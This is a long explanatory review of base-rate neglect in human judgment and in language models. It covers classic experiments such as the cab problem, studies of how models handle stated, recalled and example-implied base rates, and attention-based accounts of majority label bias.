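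She added a second witness to test whether people are just unable to combine two uncertain facts. One witness, right 80% of the time, said the cab was Green. The other, right 70% of the time, said it was Blue. Half of the people answered 55%, midway between the 80% and 30% chances of Green that the two reports suggest on their own. Averaging isn't the correct method, but it showed that they had used both reports, which ruled out that explanation. They still ignored the proportion of cabs of each color.

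Bar-Hillel concluded that people leave out a base rate because they think it is irrelevant. On her account, people rank information by relevance and judge by the more relevant item, combining items only when they seem about equally relevant. People tend to give a high rank to facts about the particular case and facts that look like causes, and the share of Blue cabs in a city is neither kind of fact.

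If this account is right, people should start combining the base rate with the evidence when the base rate seems more relevant or the evidence seems less so. In one version of the problem, two motors drive a pump, and motor A has caused 85% of past breakdowns. A device that is right 80% of the time points to motor B. The arithmetic is the same as for the cabs, but the 85% is now a sign that motor A is in bad shape. The median answer was 40%. In another version, Bar-Hillel kept the cabs but replaced the witness with a victim who had heard an intercom, a device fitted in 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue ones. The evidence was then a general statistic about cabs, like the base rate, and the median answer was 48%.

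These groups were small (39 and 35 people), and the results were less clear across all seven problems of this kind. The medians ranged from 38% to 75%, and the most common answer was still 80%. Relevance seems to affect whether people use a base rate more than how well they use it.

Koehler (1996) argued in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* that psychologists had oversold the idea that people ignore base rates. His review found that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and use them more when the rates are reliable and when they have learned them implicitly instead of being told them. He also criticized the use of Bayes' rule as the standard for correct judgment, because few real tasks fit the rule without extra assumptions, real base rates are often ambiguous or unstable, and researchers seldom check what their participants assumed.

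The cab problem illustrates Koehler's critique. The answer of 41% is right only if each Blue cab is as likely as each Green cab to be involved in a hit-and-run at that place and time. If the Green company runs most of the night shift, the relevant base rate is different, and a person has reason to distrust the 85%. A published reply, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), described Koehler's critique as persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard.

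The later evidence partly supports both sides. The Americans in the 2025 replication did respond to the base rate, as Koehler would expect. But their twofold shift was far short of 5.44, even though the problem specified the population and the numbers. That shift would be reasonable only if people seriously doubted the description of the sampling, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

### Conservatism, the opposite error

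In the 1960s psychologists worried about a different mistake, that people revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. The American psychologist Ward Edwards called this conservatism. He described two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 30% red. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, returning each one before the next draw, and eight are red. The chance that it is the mostly red bag is 97%, but most people say about 70%.

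The conservative answer of 70% in Edwards's problem means that b, the weight on the evidence, is too low. Many accounts describe conservatism as putting too much weight on the base rate, but that can't explain this answer. The bags are equally likely at the start, so the prior odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero, which contributes nothing whatever its weight. Since a, the weight on the base rate, can be low at the same time as b, one person can be conservative and also neglect base rates.

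Bar-Hillel asked people to imagine ten urns, some with 75% blue beads and the rest with 75% red. One urn is picked at random and four beads are drawn from it. She then asked how likely it was that the urn was mostly blue.

| Mostly blue urns | Beads drawn | Correct answer | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 3 blue, 1 red | 97% | 75% |
| 5 of 10 | 3 blue, 1 red | 90% | 75% |
| 8 of 10 | 1 blue, 3 red | 31% | 25% |
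| 5 of 10 | 1 blue, 3 red | 10% | 25% |

The most common answer is the proportion of blue beads in the draw. It stays the same when the number of mostly blue urns goes from five to eight, so people who give it ignore the base rate completely. In the first two rows this answer looks conservative because the correct answers are so high. In the third row it is too extreme, because the evidence should lower the probability from 80% to 31% and these people lower it to 25%. A researcher can therefore get conservatism or its opposite by choosing the numbers. But only between a quarter and two fifths of people gave the most common answer, so this explains only some people's judgments.

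The story around the numbers also seems to matter. Studies of conservatism mostly used urns and several draws, while studies of neglect mostly used realistic stories and a single piece of evidence, so it was hard to tell whether the story or the amount of evidence explained the different results. *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* (Kopp, 2025) separated the two, using data Kopp had collected in 1988. Each of 48 people, nearly all students, solved urn problems and cab problems with the same structure, some with one draw or witness and some with three. They leaned towards the base rates in the urn problems and towards the evidence in the cab problems. Kopp's explanation is that urns draw attention to the prior odds because they resemble a lottery, while an eyewitness draws attention away from them.

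### Rates people read and rates they experience

Psychologists' view of how well people reason statistically reversed within a few years. Lejarraga and Hertwig point out that a 1967 review of more than 160 experiments concluded that probability theory was a good basis for describing how people make inferences. By 1974, Tversky and Kahneman were arguing that people rely on a few rules of thumb instead.

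Part of the explanation may be that the experiments had changed. Reani, Davies and colleagues (2019) contrast two traditions in *Evidencing How Experience and Problem Format Affect Probabilistic Reasoning Through Interaction Analysis*. In the older one, people watched chips come out of a bag one after another and judged as they went, and their answers were conservative but fairly close to correct. In the later one, they read a paragraph of percentages. In a classic example, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. A woman with a positive mammogram therefore has about an 8% chance of cancer, but most of the physicians who answered said 70% to 80%. The two traditions differ in roughly the way that showing a base rate through a prompt's examples differs from stating it in the prompt.

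#### Natural frequencies

A written problem is closer to experience when it replaces percentages with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases that all come from one starting group. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) gives an example with an infection. In percentages, 10% of people are infected, and a test is positive for 60% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people. In natural frequencies, 10 of 100 people are infected and 6 of those 10 test positive, while 18 of the 90 uninfected people test positive. So 6 of the 24 people who test positive, or 25%, are infected.

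In a well-known set of experiments that Johnson and Tubau describe, about 50% of answers were correct with natural frequencies and 16% with percentages. Natural frequencies make the calculation much easier because the counts already reflect the base rate. There are only 6 infected people with a positive test partly because there were only 10 infected people to begin with. Someone can therefore reach the correct answer, 6 out of 24, without ever thinking about the base rate, and might not know what to do if the next town had twice as many infections and the problem didn't supply new counts.

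Researchers disagree about why the format works. Some think evolution equipped people to handle counts of things they encounter. Others, including Barbey and Sloman, think it works because counts show how groups nest inside other groups, and that people can reason about these groups in any format that makes the nesting clear. Both sides now accept that frequencies without the nested structure help little more than percentages do, which supports the second view on that point. This fits Kopp's finding that rewording the problems as long-run frequencies reduced neither conservatism nor base-rate neglect.

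People often neglect base rates even when problems are presented in natural frequencies. Reani and colleagues note that over more than twenty years of experiments, about 76% of people still got the answer wrong with this format. Gigerenzer's (1991) claim in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* that apparently stable errors vanish once researchers stop confusing the probability of a single case with a frequency is therefore too strong for base-rate neglect.

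#### Learning from cases

Going through the cases one at a time seems to help more. In *Experiencing statistical information improves children's and adults' inferences*, Schulze and Hertwig (2022) tested 100 adults and 100 children aged 8 to 11 in Berlin. Half of each group read problems with percentages. For the other half, an experimenter shuffled a deck of cards, each showing one case, and turned them over one by one. Only exactly correct answers counted. Adults solved 18% of the written problems, well above the 4% that Schulze and Hertwig quote as the usual figure. With cards, adults solved 79%. Children solved 3% of the written problems and 53% of the problems with cards, so children with cards did far better than adults with text.

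The improvement is too large to dismiss, but experience may not explain all of it. The experimenter sorted the cards into groups, left them on the table, and asked for a count instead of a probability. A child could answer by counting the cards in the two relevant piles, which were natural frequencies in physical form. An experiment that hid each card after showing it, and asked both halves for the same kind of answer, would come closer to measuring the effect of experience. Solved cases in a few-shot prompt stay in view as the cards did, but they aren't sorted into piles.

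Seeing evidence in sequence doesn't cure neglect either. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, worked out what should happen to someone who underweights the prior at every step of a sequence. After each bead from an urn, the person's current belief becomes the prior for the next one:

log odds after this bead = a × log odds before it + log likelihood ratio of this bead

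If a is 1, the order of the beads makes no difference. If a is 0.8, for example, each bead loses a fifth of its remaining influence whenever a new one arrives, so after ten more beads it has about a tenth of its original influence. The person's belief then depends on the order, and the latest beads count most, even though the person has seen all of them. Two online studies found the order effects that the model predicts.

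Experience is also a poor guide to rare outcomes, because a small sample may not include any. People judge these outcomes better from a written statistic.

People's experience may also come from the wrong population. Reani and colleagues found that people were more likely to solve a problem correctly the closer its numbers were to what they reported from their own lives. Some may have been answering from memory, which gives the right result only when the remembered numbers match those in the problem. A hospital specialist who has spent years seeing patients referred with symptoms knows the base rate among them well, but that rate is far too high for people who come in for routine screening.

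## When the base rate is stated or must be recalled

By 2024 the best language models could solve textbook base-rate problems that most people get wrong. But they almost ignored a stated base rate when the person in the prompt fit a stereotype, and they also had trouble when they had to recall the rate themselves.

The clearest evidence comes from three tests that Li and Rui ran in July and August 2024 for *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*. The first gave the models every number they needed, the second gave them the base rate but not the likelihood ratio, and the third gave them neither.

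### When the prompt supplies every number

For the first test, Li and Rui gave 15 models 16 problems adapted from the psychology literature. One was the cab problem, changed to ask about an attacker's height. In a certain city 15% of people are at least 185 cm tall, and a witness who is right about height 80% of the time says the attacker was that tall. The probability that the witness is right is 41%, the same as in the cab problem. The five strongest models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, got it right in 96% of attempts, while the six small or outdated models did so in 11%. Fewer than 35% of people had solved the version written for people.

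These scores may slightly overstate the models' ability. The story was new, but the numbers came from the famous problem, so a model could have remembered the 41%. In *CBEval* (2024), GPT-4o recognised a similar question as a test of the base-rate fallacy and answered it correctly, while the smaller GPT-4o mini did not.

The models also made mistakes on a version that people find easier, in which the 15% was the share of attackers who are tall instead of the share of residents. The strongest models' score fell to 75%. This prompt added that the city had about as many tall people as short ones, and some models may have used that even split as the base rate, which would give an answer of 80%.

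The models' worst score, 39%, is probably due more to an error in the answer key than to their reasoning. In that problem, a second witness, who is right 70% of the time, contradicts the first. This lowers the probability to 23% (the odds are 15/85 × 4 × 3/7), but Li and Rui accepted only answers between 40% and 43%, so a model that answered correctly got no credit.

### The professor problem

Because descriptions of real people don't come with a likelihood ratio, Li and Rui's second test was a version of the engineer problem. In the prompt, psychologists had written descriptions of 100 successful professors, and the one shown was picked at random. In one version, 75 of the professors were computer scientists and 25 worked in the humanities. In the other, the numbers were reversed. The model had to give its probability that the man described, Jason, was a computer scientist.

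In the neutral description, Jason was able, motivated and well liked, much like Dick in the 1973 experiment. In the second he enjoyed coding and mathematical puzzles, and in the third he was imaginative, emotional and not very technical. Li and Rui gave each of the three descriptions to six models 300 times and averaged the answers. The table shows how much the odds rose when the share of computer scientists went from 25% to 75%. The correct rise is ninefold in every cell.

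| | Neutral description | Computer-science stereotype | Humanities stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | 9.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Mistral Large | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

With the neutral description, four of the six models changed the odds ninefold or nearly ninefold. This shows that they used the stated base rate, but not that they can combine it with other evidence. When a description reveals nothing, the right answer is the base rate, so a model only has to repeat the number in the prompt.

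With either stereotype, every model's ratio fell to between 1 and 2.6. In the engineer experiments that Li and Rui use for comparison, people's odds rose about twofold when they should have risen 5.44-fold. On the scale of the regression test, where 1 is correct, people gave the base rate a weight of about 0.4. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched people on the computer-science description. All the other results correspond to weights below 0.25, so in those cases the models neglected the base rate more than people do.

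GPT-4o put the chance that the man who likes coding was a computer scientist at 78% when most of the professors were computer scientists and 74% when most were not. These answers are inconsistent, because the first is right only if the description is 1.2 times as common among computer scientists as among humanities professors, and the second only if it is 8.5 times as common.

Three descriptions are a small sample, and Li and Rui wrote the two stereotypes to be as extreme as possible. Still, *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) also reports that models prioritize personality traits over base rates.

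### Changing "indicate" to "compute"

Li and Rui then asked GPT-4o to "compute" the probability instead of "indicate" it, and the model stopped neglecting the base rate. For the man who likes coding, its answers became 95% and 67%, a tenfold difference in the odds. Both answers imply a likelihood ratio of about 6, so they are consistent with each other. For the imaginative man, the answers were 41% and 8%, an 8.5-fold difference in the odds. Keeping "indicate" but asking for the "posterior" or "posterior probability" worked about as well.

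GPT-4o evidently had all the information it needed for the Bayesian answer, including an estimate of how strongly the description pointed to computer science, but the original question didn't prompt it to combine that information. This suggests that the model can apply Bayes' rule but doesn't always recognize when it applies.

Li and Rui report that the new wording made the model work through the rule step by step. The answers may therefore have changed because the model had room to write out a calculation, rather than because the wording signaled that one was needed. An experiment could separate these explanations by asking the model to "compute" but allowing it to reply only with a number. Either way, the new answers are consistent but not necessarily accurate, because nobody knows whether the description's true likelihood ratio is 6.

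More explicit hints also help. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, wrote 205 multiple-choice questions that each contain a reasoning trap, 40 of them about base rates. GPT-4 got 33% of all the questions right with an ordinary prompt. Its score rose to 68% when the prompt asked it to define cognitive bias and look for instances in its own reasoning, and to 79% when the prompt named the particular fallacy. A user who can name the fallacy in advance needs little help, but GPT-4o identified the exact trap by itself in 65% of the questions.

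Instructions to avoid bias can also reduce accuracy. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that such instructions lowered it by 4.4% on a set of problems that mixed base rates with anchoring, sunk costs and preference for the status quo. They tested three models, GPT-4o mini and two open models of similar age. Neither paper's scores isolate the base-rate questions, so the "compute" result is better evidence about base rates, even though it comes from one model.

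### A conjecture about training

Li and Rui conjecture that a model's two ways of judging the same question come from different parts of its training. Developers fine-tune chat models on many worked mathematics problems, which would teach a model to apply Bayes' rule when a question looks like an exercise. They also use preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers and a separate reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. The chat model then learns to produce answers that score well.

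The reward model's training loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

where σ is a function that turns the gap between the scores into a probability. Li and Rui point out that each comparison contains exactly one preferred and one rejected answer, so the loss takes no account of any base rate. They think this teaches models to seize on whatever features distinguish the two, and that the habit carries over to judging people by how well they fit a type.

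The argument has a gap, because the base rate missing from the loss is the share of preferred answers among all answers, which is unrelated to the share of computer scientists among professors. If the people comparing answers prefer those that correctly use the 25%, the same loss will train the model to use it.

Li and Rui offer this idea as a conjecture and didn't test it. Every model in their experiments had already been through this later training, so they had no version without it for comparison. Running the professor problem on one model before and after preference training would be a fair test. A simpler possibility is that models learn to judge by resemblance from pre-training text, because the people who wrote it judge that way. The part of the conjecture about mathematics problems is more convincing because it explains why a word like "compute" makes such a difference.

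### When the model must recall the rate

Judging a person still requires a base rate when the prompt doesn't state one. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) described Steve, who is shy and helpful, to three models of the time and asked which of five professions he was likely to have. All three chose librarian. The paper counts this as an error because, without base rates, it considers the five professions equally likely. But farmers outnumber librarians whether or not the prompt gives the rates, so a careful judge would try to remember how many people do each job.

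Li and Rui's third test examined this kind of recall. They gave five models a description of Adam, a quiet American graduate student who loved animals, was curious about plants and liked puzzles. The models estimated the chance that he was studying agricultural and veterinary science, business administration or computer science. In separate conversations, they estimated the share of graduate students in each field.

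The models estimated that 2% to 5% of students were in agricultural and veterinary science, but gave Adam a 53% to 65% chance of being one of them. Those answers would be justified only if Adam's description were 35 to 55 times as common among students in that field as among other students. Across fields and question formats, the models' probabilities had correlations of at least 0.87 with their ratings of how similar Adam was to a typical student in each field. The psychology students who ranked fields for Tom W. had done much the same.

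Li and Rui also asked the models for the likelihoods, and the answers implied a ratio close to 1, meaning that the description is almost no evidence of Adam's field. I doubt that the models understood the question, which asked how likely it was that "the personality sketch was about Adam" if he was in a given field. That is a confusing way to ask how common such people are in that field. A love of animals is surely more common among future vets. The models probably did neglect the base rate, since 35 is a high ratio for a few amiable traits, but by less than their stated likelihoods imply.

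Asking for a calculation helped much less with Adam than with the professors. GPT-4o still judged by resemblance after three rewordings, including one that told it to use Bayes' rule. It worked through the steps only when a fourth told it to estimate the prior and the likelihoods and then combine them. Even then it used the wrong prior, with figures between 10% and 30%, although in a separate question it had estimated that 2% to 4% of students were in agricultural and veterinary science.

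An error this large can easily change the answer. With a likelihood ratio of 6, a prior of 3% gives a probability of 16%, and a prior of 20% gives 60%. Treating the three fields as the only ones might explain part of the error, but it would raise GPT-4o's prior only to about 11%, not 30%. Perhaps reading about Adam first makes his field seem more common. If so, an easy remedy would be to ask for the rate in a separate conversation, before the model sees any description. Li and Rui recommend stating base rates in the prompt.

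#### Recalled rates for men and women

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, reach a more favourable conclusion about recalled rates. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models' median estimates of the probability that the man was the doctor were 73% and 67%. When told that one of the two had performed surgery, the models raised their estimate that this person was the doctor to nearly 100%, close to what Bayes' rule gives from their own estimates.

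This is a weak test of base-rate use, however, because in at least 99% of trials the models answered that no nurses perform surgery. If that were true, the person who operated would have to be the doctor, whatever the base rate. The answers did depend on the order of the questions. All of Claude's 210 answers were 100% when it estimated the likelihoods first, but its median answer was 95% when it estimated them last.

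Vitali and Banaji also had the models rate a person who thought a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had. Both models rated the statement as inaccurate, unintelligent and unfair, and Claude gave it the lowest possible fairness score every time. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used such base rates themselves. But if nurses never operate, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, so the statement is wrong by the models' own figures.

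#### Recalled rates for diseases

A model's estimate of how common a disease is may reflect how often people write about it. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* gives a made-up example in which a young woman has a mobile breast lump and the model picks cancer, although a harmless fibroadenoma is far more common at her age.

*MoBayes* (2026) attributes a language model's much worse performance on the 16 rarest of 49 diseases than on the common ones, when diagnosing on its own, to how often diseases appear in text. That pattern alone is weak evidence, since a doctor who uses prevalence correctly will also miss more rare diseases than common ones. In *Counting Clues* (2025), a simple program that ranks diagnoses by how often they appear alongside the patient's symptoms in large collections of text can match a language model. This makes the explanation more plausible but doesn't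 prove that models rely on the same counts.

Describing the setting can shift these recalled rates, even without numbers. In *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 322 cases from a radiology journal's quiz and asked for three possible diagnoses. The three included the correct diagnosis in 64.9% of cases. This rose to 70.2% when they told the model that the cases came from a quiz that favours rare diseases, and fell to 59.9% when they told it that the patient had come to a primary care clinic.

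The fall is as encouraging as the rise. Rare diseases are less likely in primary care, so a model that uses the stated setting should do worse when that setting is false. The results can't show whether Claude adjusted enough for the setting, because nobody knows how much more common each disease is in the quiz.

### Predictions about real people

Cruz and colleagues used US census records of real people to test models that had to recall the base rate. The prompt named the population, US residents in 2018, but gave no examples or base rate. The main task was to predict from ten facts about a person whether they earned more than $50,000. About 37% of the people in the test data did.

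Most of the 17 language models ranked people well. Given one person who earned more than $50,000 and one who didn't, they typically gave the higher earner the higher score about 85% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple statistical model fitted to 1.5 million records. But the probabilities that the language models assigned to the answer letters differed from the real frequencies by 14 to 63 percentage points on average, compared with 3 points for the statistical model.

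Ranking people doesn't depend on the base rate, because changing it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. A model can therefore recall which facts go with a high income and still be badly wrong about how many people have one. In an extreme case, two small Gemma models predicted a high income for everyone and were right only 37% of the time.

Most of the errors followed a different pattern, in which models that had only been pre-trained gave nearly everyone a score close to 50%, while versions fine-tuned to follow instructions often gave scores near 0% or 100%. For one model, Mixtral 8x7B, Cruz and colleagues also cut the prompt to each person's race and place of birth, which should leave any estimate fairly close to the base rate. Both versions became less confident, but the fine-tuned version's scores still varied much more from person to person than the other's, which suggests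 that it gave weak evidence too much weight. Having models write a number instead of choosing a letter helped most of the fine-tuned models, as it did GPT-4o mini.

Cruz and colleagues' results don't show how much weight the models gave the base rate, because the population never changed. Their software can limit the records to a narrower population, such as college graduates in California. Researchers could measure that weight by naming the narrower population in the prompt and checking whether the scores for otherwise identical people change by the right amount.

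#### Predicting reoffending

*Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) compared three language models with people and with COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. The data covered 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 47.6% of whom were arrested again within two years. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo read each defendant's age, sex, charge and record, and answered yes or no to whether the person would commit another crime. For the human predictions, Mallari and colleagues took the majority vote of 20 online workers who had judged each defendant from the same description in an earlier study.

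All three models predicted reoffending more often than the true rate of 47.6%, while the people and COMPAS came close to that rate. The models were no more accurate than the people. Their predictions matched the people's for 83% to 87% of defendants and COMPAS's for only 60% to 67%, so they seem to have assessed the files much as lay people do, but with a greater tendency to predict reoffending.

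The models may have recalled too high a rate of reoffending, but yes-or-no answers can't establish that. A model might recall the right rate and give too much weight to a prior conviction, or answer yes at a probability of 40% because it treats a missed reoffender as the worse error. COMPAS's share of yes predictions also depends on a cutoff, since Mallari and colleagues counted scores of 5 or more out of 10 as a yes.

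Another of their experiments suggests that the lean towards yes doesn't reflect a fixed estimate of the rate. GPT-4o and Llama generally answered yes less often when the prompt included a photo, and a blank placeholder had almost the same effect as a face. The prompts with photos also gave the model the role of a judge, which the others did not, so the photo may not be the cause. But neither a blank image nor the role of judge provides any information about how many defendants reoffend.

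### Does step-by-step reasoning remove the neglect?

Step-by-step reasoning seems to remove most base-rate neglect when a problem is clearly a calculation and the model is given the numbers. There is much less evidence that it helps a model recall the right rate or recognise that a description of a person calls for a calculation.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) provides the best evidence on calculation. It compared models with their reasoning mode off and on, using a twenty-questions task and a protein-identification task. With reasoning off, recent models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. Reasoning brought the probabilities much closer to Bayes' rule, and for modern reasoning models the error was close to zero however many pieces of evidence they had to combine. GPT-4o's failure to calculate the probability for Jason is therefore unlikely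 to reflect a lasting limit on what models can calculate. But the protein task doesn't involve stereotypes, and Li and Rui ran the professor problem two months before OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested o1-preview on base rates it had to recall. The model estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result in five primary care cases, which 553 doctors, nurses and other practitioners had also judged. Published research supplied the reference values. Although o1-preview is a reasoning model, it did about as well as the older GPT-4, and was clearly closer to the reference values only for the cardiac stress test. In the same paper, o1-preview was much better than GPT-4 at explaining diagnoses, earning a perfect score for its written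 clinical reasoning in 78 of 80 cases, against 47 for GPT-4.

Training can also make models mention base rates more often. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models for covering all the evidence and for reasoning from the evidence to an explanation. The model whose reasoning they analysed came to mention prior plausibility more often, although they had not directly rewarded this. But a model can mention a prior without giving it the right weight, as GPT-4o's estimate of 10% to 30% for Adam's field shows.

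Models still have difficulty diagnosing real patients. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) had models order tests and make diagnoses in real emergency cases of chest pain, and traced their clinical reasoning failures to a shared habit of letting a single test value decide the diagnosis. Base-rate neglect would produce this habit, because a model that ignores how rare a condition is would overlook that a positive test for it is often a false alarm. Ignoring the rest of the patient's record would also produce it. Telling the two causes apart would require giving the models the same record and test result with different base rates.

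## When the base rate is shown through examples

A prompt can show a base rate without stating it, through the mix of labels on its examples. This mix affects the model's answers, an effect researchers have called majority label bias since 2021. They still disagree about how the effect arises and whether it is a mistake.

### Majority label bias and recency bias

The name comes from Zhao and colleagues. They gave a small version of GPT-3 four sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and asked it to label a new one. Half of the new sentences were positive, but when the examples contained more of one label, the model gave that label far more than half the time.

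The order of the examples mattered too. GPT-3 favoured labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias), and the last example could outweigh the majority. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of the new sentences negative. In a prompt with one example of each label, reversing their order cut accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

The model showed both tendencies when it had to complete facts, such as where someone was born. After four solved examples, it repeated one of their answers 50.2% of the time, although one of those four was correct only 24.7% of the time. It overused the fourth answer by 16 percentage points and the first by 8.5.

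Despite these biases, GPT-3 could still distinguish good reviews from bad ones. With one prompt, it labeled too many sentences positive, but raising the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 68% would have made it 94% accurate. The prompt and the model's own bias had roughly doubled the odds of "positive" for every sentence. A wrong base rate also multiplies the odds by the same factor in every case.

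### Tests on later models

Majority label bias also appeared in a multilingual model on a task with three equally common labels. Examples split evenly among the labels gave higher accuracy than randomly drawn ones in all 15 languages tested, but by less than two points on average.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* that the mix of labels in the examples matters little. They gave three models 16 examples, either in a prompt or as data for supervised training, which changes the model's weights. They made the mix more lopsided, up to 15 to 1 in tasks with two labels. From the most even mix to the most lopsided, the largest model's average score fell by 5 points with prompting and by 15 with supervised training.

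Few-shot prompting therefore withstood imbalance better, but the mix may still have affected it. The scores are macro-F1, which weights each label equally. On an evenly split test with two labels, always giving the same label scores 33%, and guessing at random scores about 50%. With the most lopsided mix, the largest model scored 34% on the two-label tasks after supervised training, so it must have given the majority label almost every time. With prompting it scored 53.5%, not much better than random guessing. The prompted scores also varied widely from run to run, so some prompts may have worked well while others produced the same label every time.

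Even a single example can distort the answers of newer small models. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested whether models could judge if one sentence follows from another. On one dataset, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 matched the true mix of labels more closely with no example than with one, whatever that example's label. With one example, Phi-4 gave the same label every time.

### How attention could produce the bias

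In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) proposed a mechanism based on attention heads, the model components that carry information from one position in the text to another. A head gives each earlier position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and copies information from each in proportion to its weight.

They studied two models, Llama-7B and GPT-J, and replaced the usual labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar" so that the models had to learn from the examples. About 1% of the attention heads mattered a great deal. Six in each model promoted "foo" and six promoted "bar". Disabling the six that promoted the correct answer reduced average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%.

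On their account, the model's early layers gather information about each example at the position of its label, and about the new case at the end of the prompt. The important heads, in later layers, then compare the new case with each example and give more weight to the labels of similar ones. They copy the labels towards the output in proportion to these weights.

Majority label bias occurs because the weights of examples with the same label add up. If the new case is equally similar to four examples, and three of them are labelled "foo", then "foo" gets three quarters of the weight. Recency bias occurs because the weights also depend on position, with later examples getting more.

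This mechanism could implement Bayes' rule. In the loan prompt with nine repaid loans and one default, a head might give the default four times as much weight as each repaid loan because it is more similar to the new applicant. The label "default" then gets 4/13 of the weight, or 31%, which is the correct probability for a base rate of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 4. If the head gives the default only 1.5 times as much weight, the label's share falls to 14%. The model would then seem to overweight the base rate because it gave the evidence too little weight.

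#### How well the evidence supports it

Yu and Ananiadou's result and an experiment in *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) are good evidence that a few attention heads carry the labels to the output, at least in small models. Liu gave the small model Pythia-1B prompts with eight examples that all had the same label, which was wrong for the new case. Copying the attention activity that better examples produced into three of the model's 16 layers raised the probability of the correct answer from 5% to 43%, almost the 44% that the better examples gave. However, disabling the heads that seemed most responsible didn't remove the bias, so other parts of the model can apparently carry the labels too.

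The evidence that summed attention weights *cause* majority label bias is weaker. When Yu and Ananiadou removed a "foo" example, the total weight on "foo" fell and the weight on "bar" rose, but this is expected because the weights have to add up to 1. Their corrections are a better test. Boosting the rarer label reduced the effect of an uneven mix on accuracy by only 22%, and removing the influence of position from the important heads reduced the effect of order by only 17%.

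Wang and colleagues also measured attention, and their results are hard to reconcile with this account. GPT-J's ratio of attention between two labels was 0.91 both when the labels had the same number of examples and when one had ten times as many as the other. If attention added up across examples, the ratio should have changed about tenfold. One possible explanation is that Wang and colleagues didn't single out the few heads that Yu and Ananiadou found important, so the other heads may have hidden the change.

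### What models learn from coin flips

The film reviews and loans combine a base rate with evidence about each case. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used a biased coin, which provides no such evidence and leaves only the rate to learn. They tested open models with up to about 12 billion parameters, some only pre-trained and others also tuned to follow instructions.

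The models first predicted the result of a coin flip with no information about the coin, using 50 wordings of the prompt, such as "I just flipped a coin, and it came up". Every model gave heads a higher probability than tails.

They then added a sentence stating the bias, such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time." The models without instruction tuning generally gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, whatever the stated bias. The instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the coin always landed on the same side, but they still leaned towards heads. Their advantage may be specific to coins, because the models without instruction tuning generally did better with dice.

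These results may understate how well the instruction-tuned models estimated the base rate. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that such models describe a whole distribution more accurately than they sample from it one draw at a time. A model may therefore estimate the 20% rate correctly and still not give "heads" a 20% probability as the next word.

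#### Learning from a sequence of flips

Giving example flips worked much better than stating the coin's bias. Three flips brought Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities considerably closer to the true bias, and more flips brought them closer still, but some error remained after 100 flips.

To see how the models updated, Gupta and colleagues showed them 100 flips in which the chance of heads was 75% for the first 50 and 25% for the rest. They compared the models' probabilities with a version of Bayes' rule that gradually forgets. It keeps a count of heads and a count of tails. At each new flip it multiplies both counts by a number γ (gamma), then adds 1 to the count for the side that came up. The estimated chance of heads is

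heads count / (heads count + tails count)

If γ is 1, every flip counts equally, as in the ordinary rule. A lower γ makes older flips count less. The ordinary rule matched the general shape of the models' answers, but a γ below 1 fitted better, in some cases almost perfectly. The table gives the best-fitting γ for three pairs of models. The number in brackets, 1/(1 − γ), is the largest total weight that all past flips can have, measured in full-weight flips.

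| | Without instruction tuning | With instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 (8 flips) | 0.47 (2 flips) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 (2 flips) | 0.31 (1.4 flips) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 (3 flips) | 0.91 (11 flips) |

The discount on older flips is severe for several of these models, though Gupta and colleagues describe it as slight. In the instruction-tuned Llama, a flip five places back has only 2% of the weight of the latest one. This looks like another form of recency bias, and people who underweight their prior at every step of a sequence show a similar pattern. Some forgetting was sensible because the coin's bias changed halfway through the 100 flips, but one change doesn't justify relying mostly on the last two.

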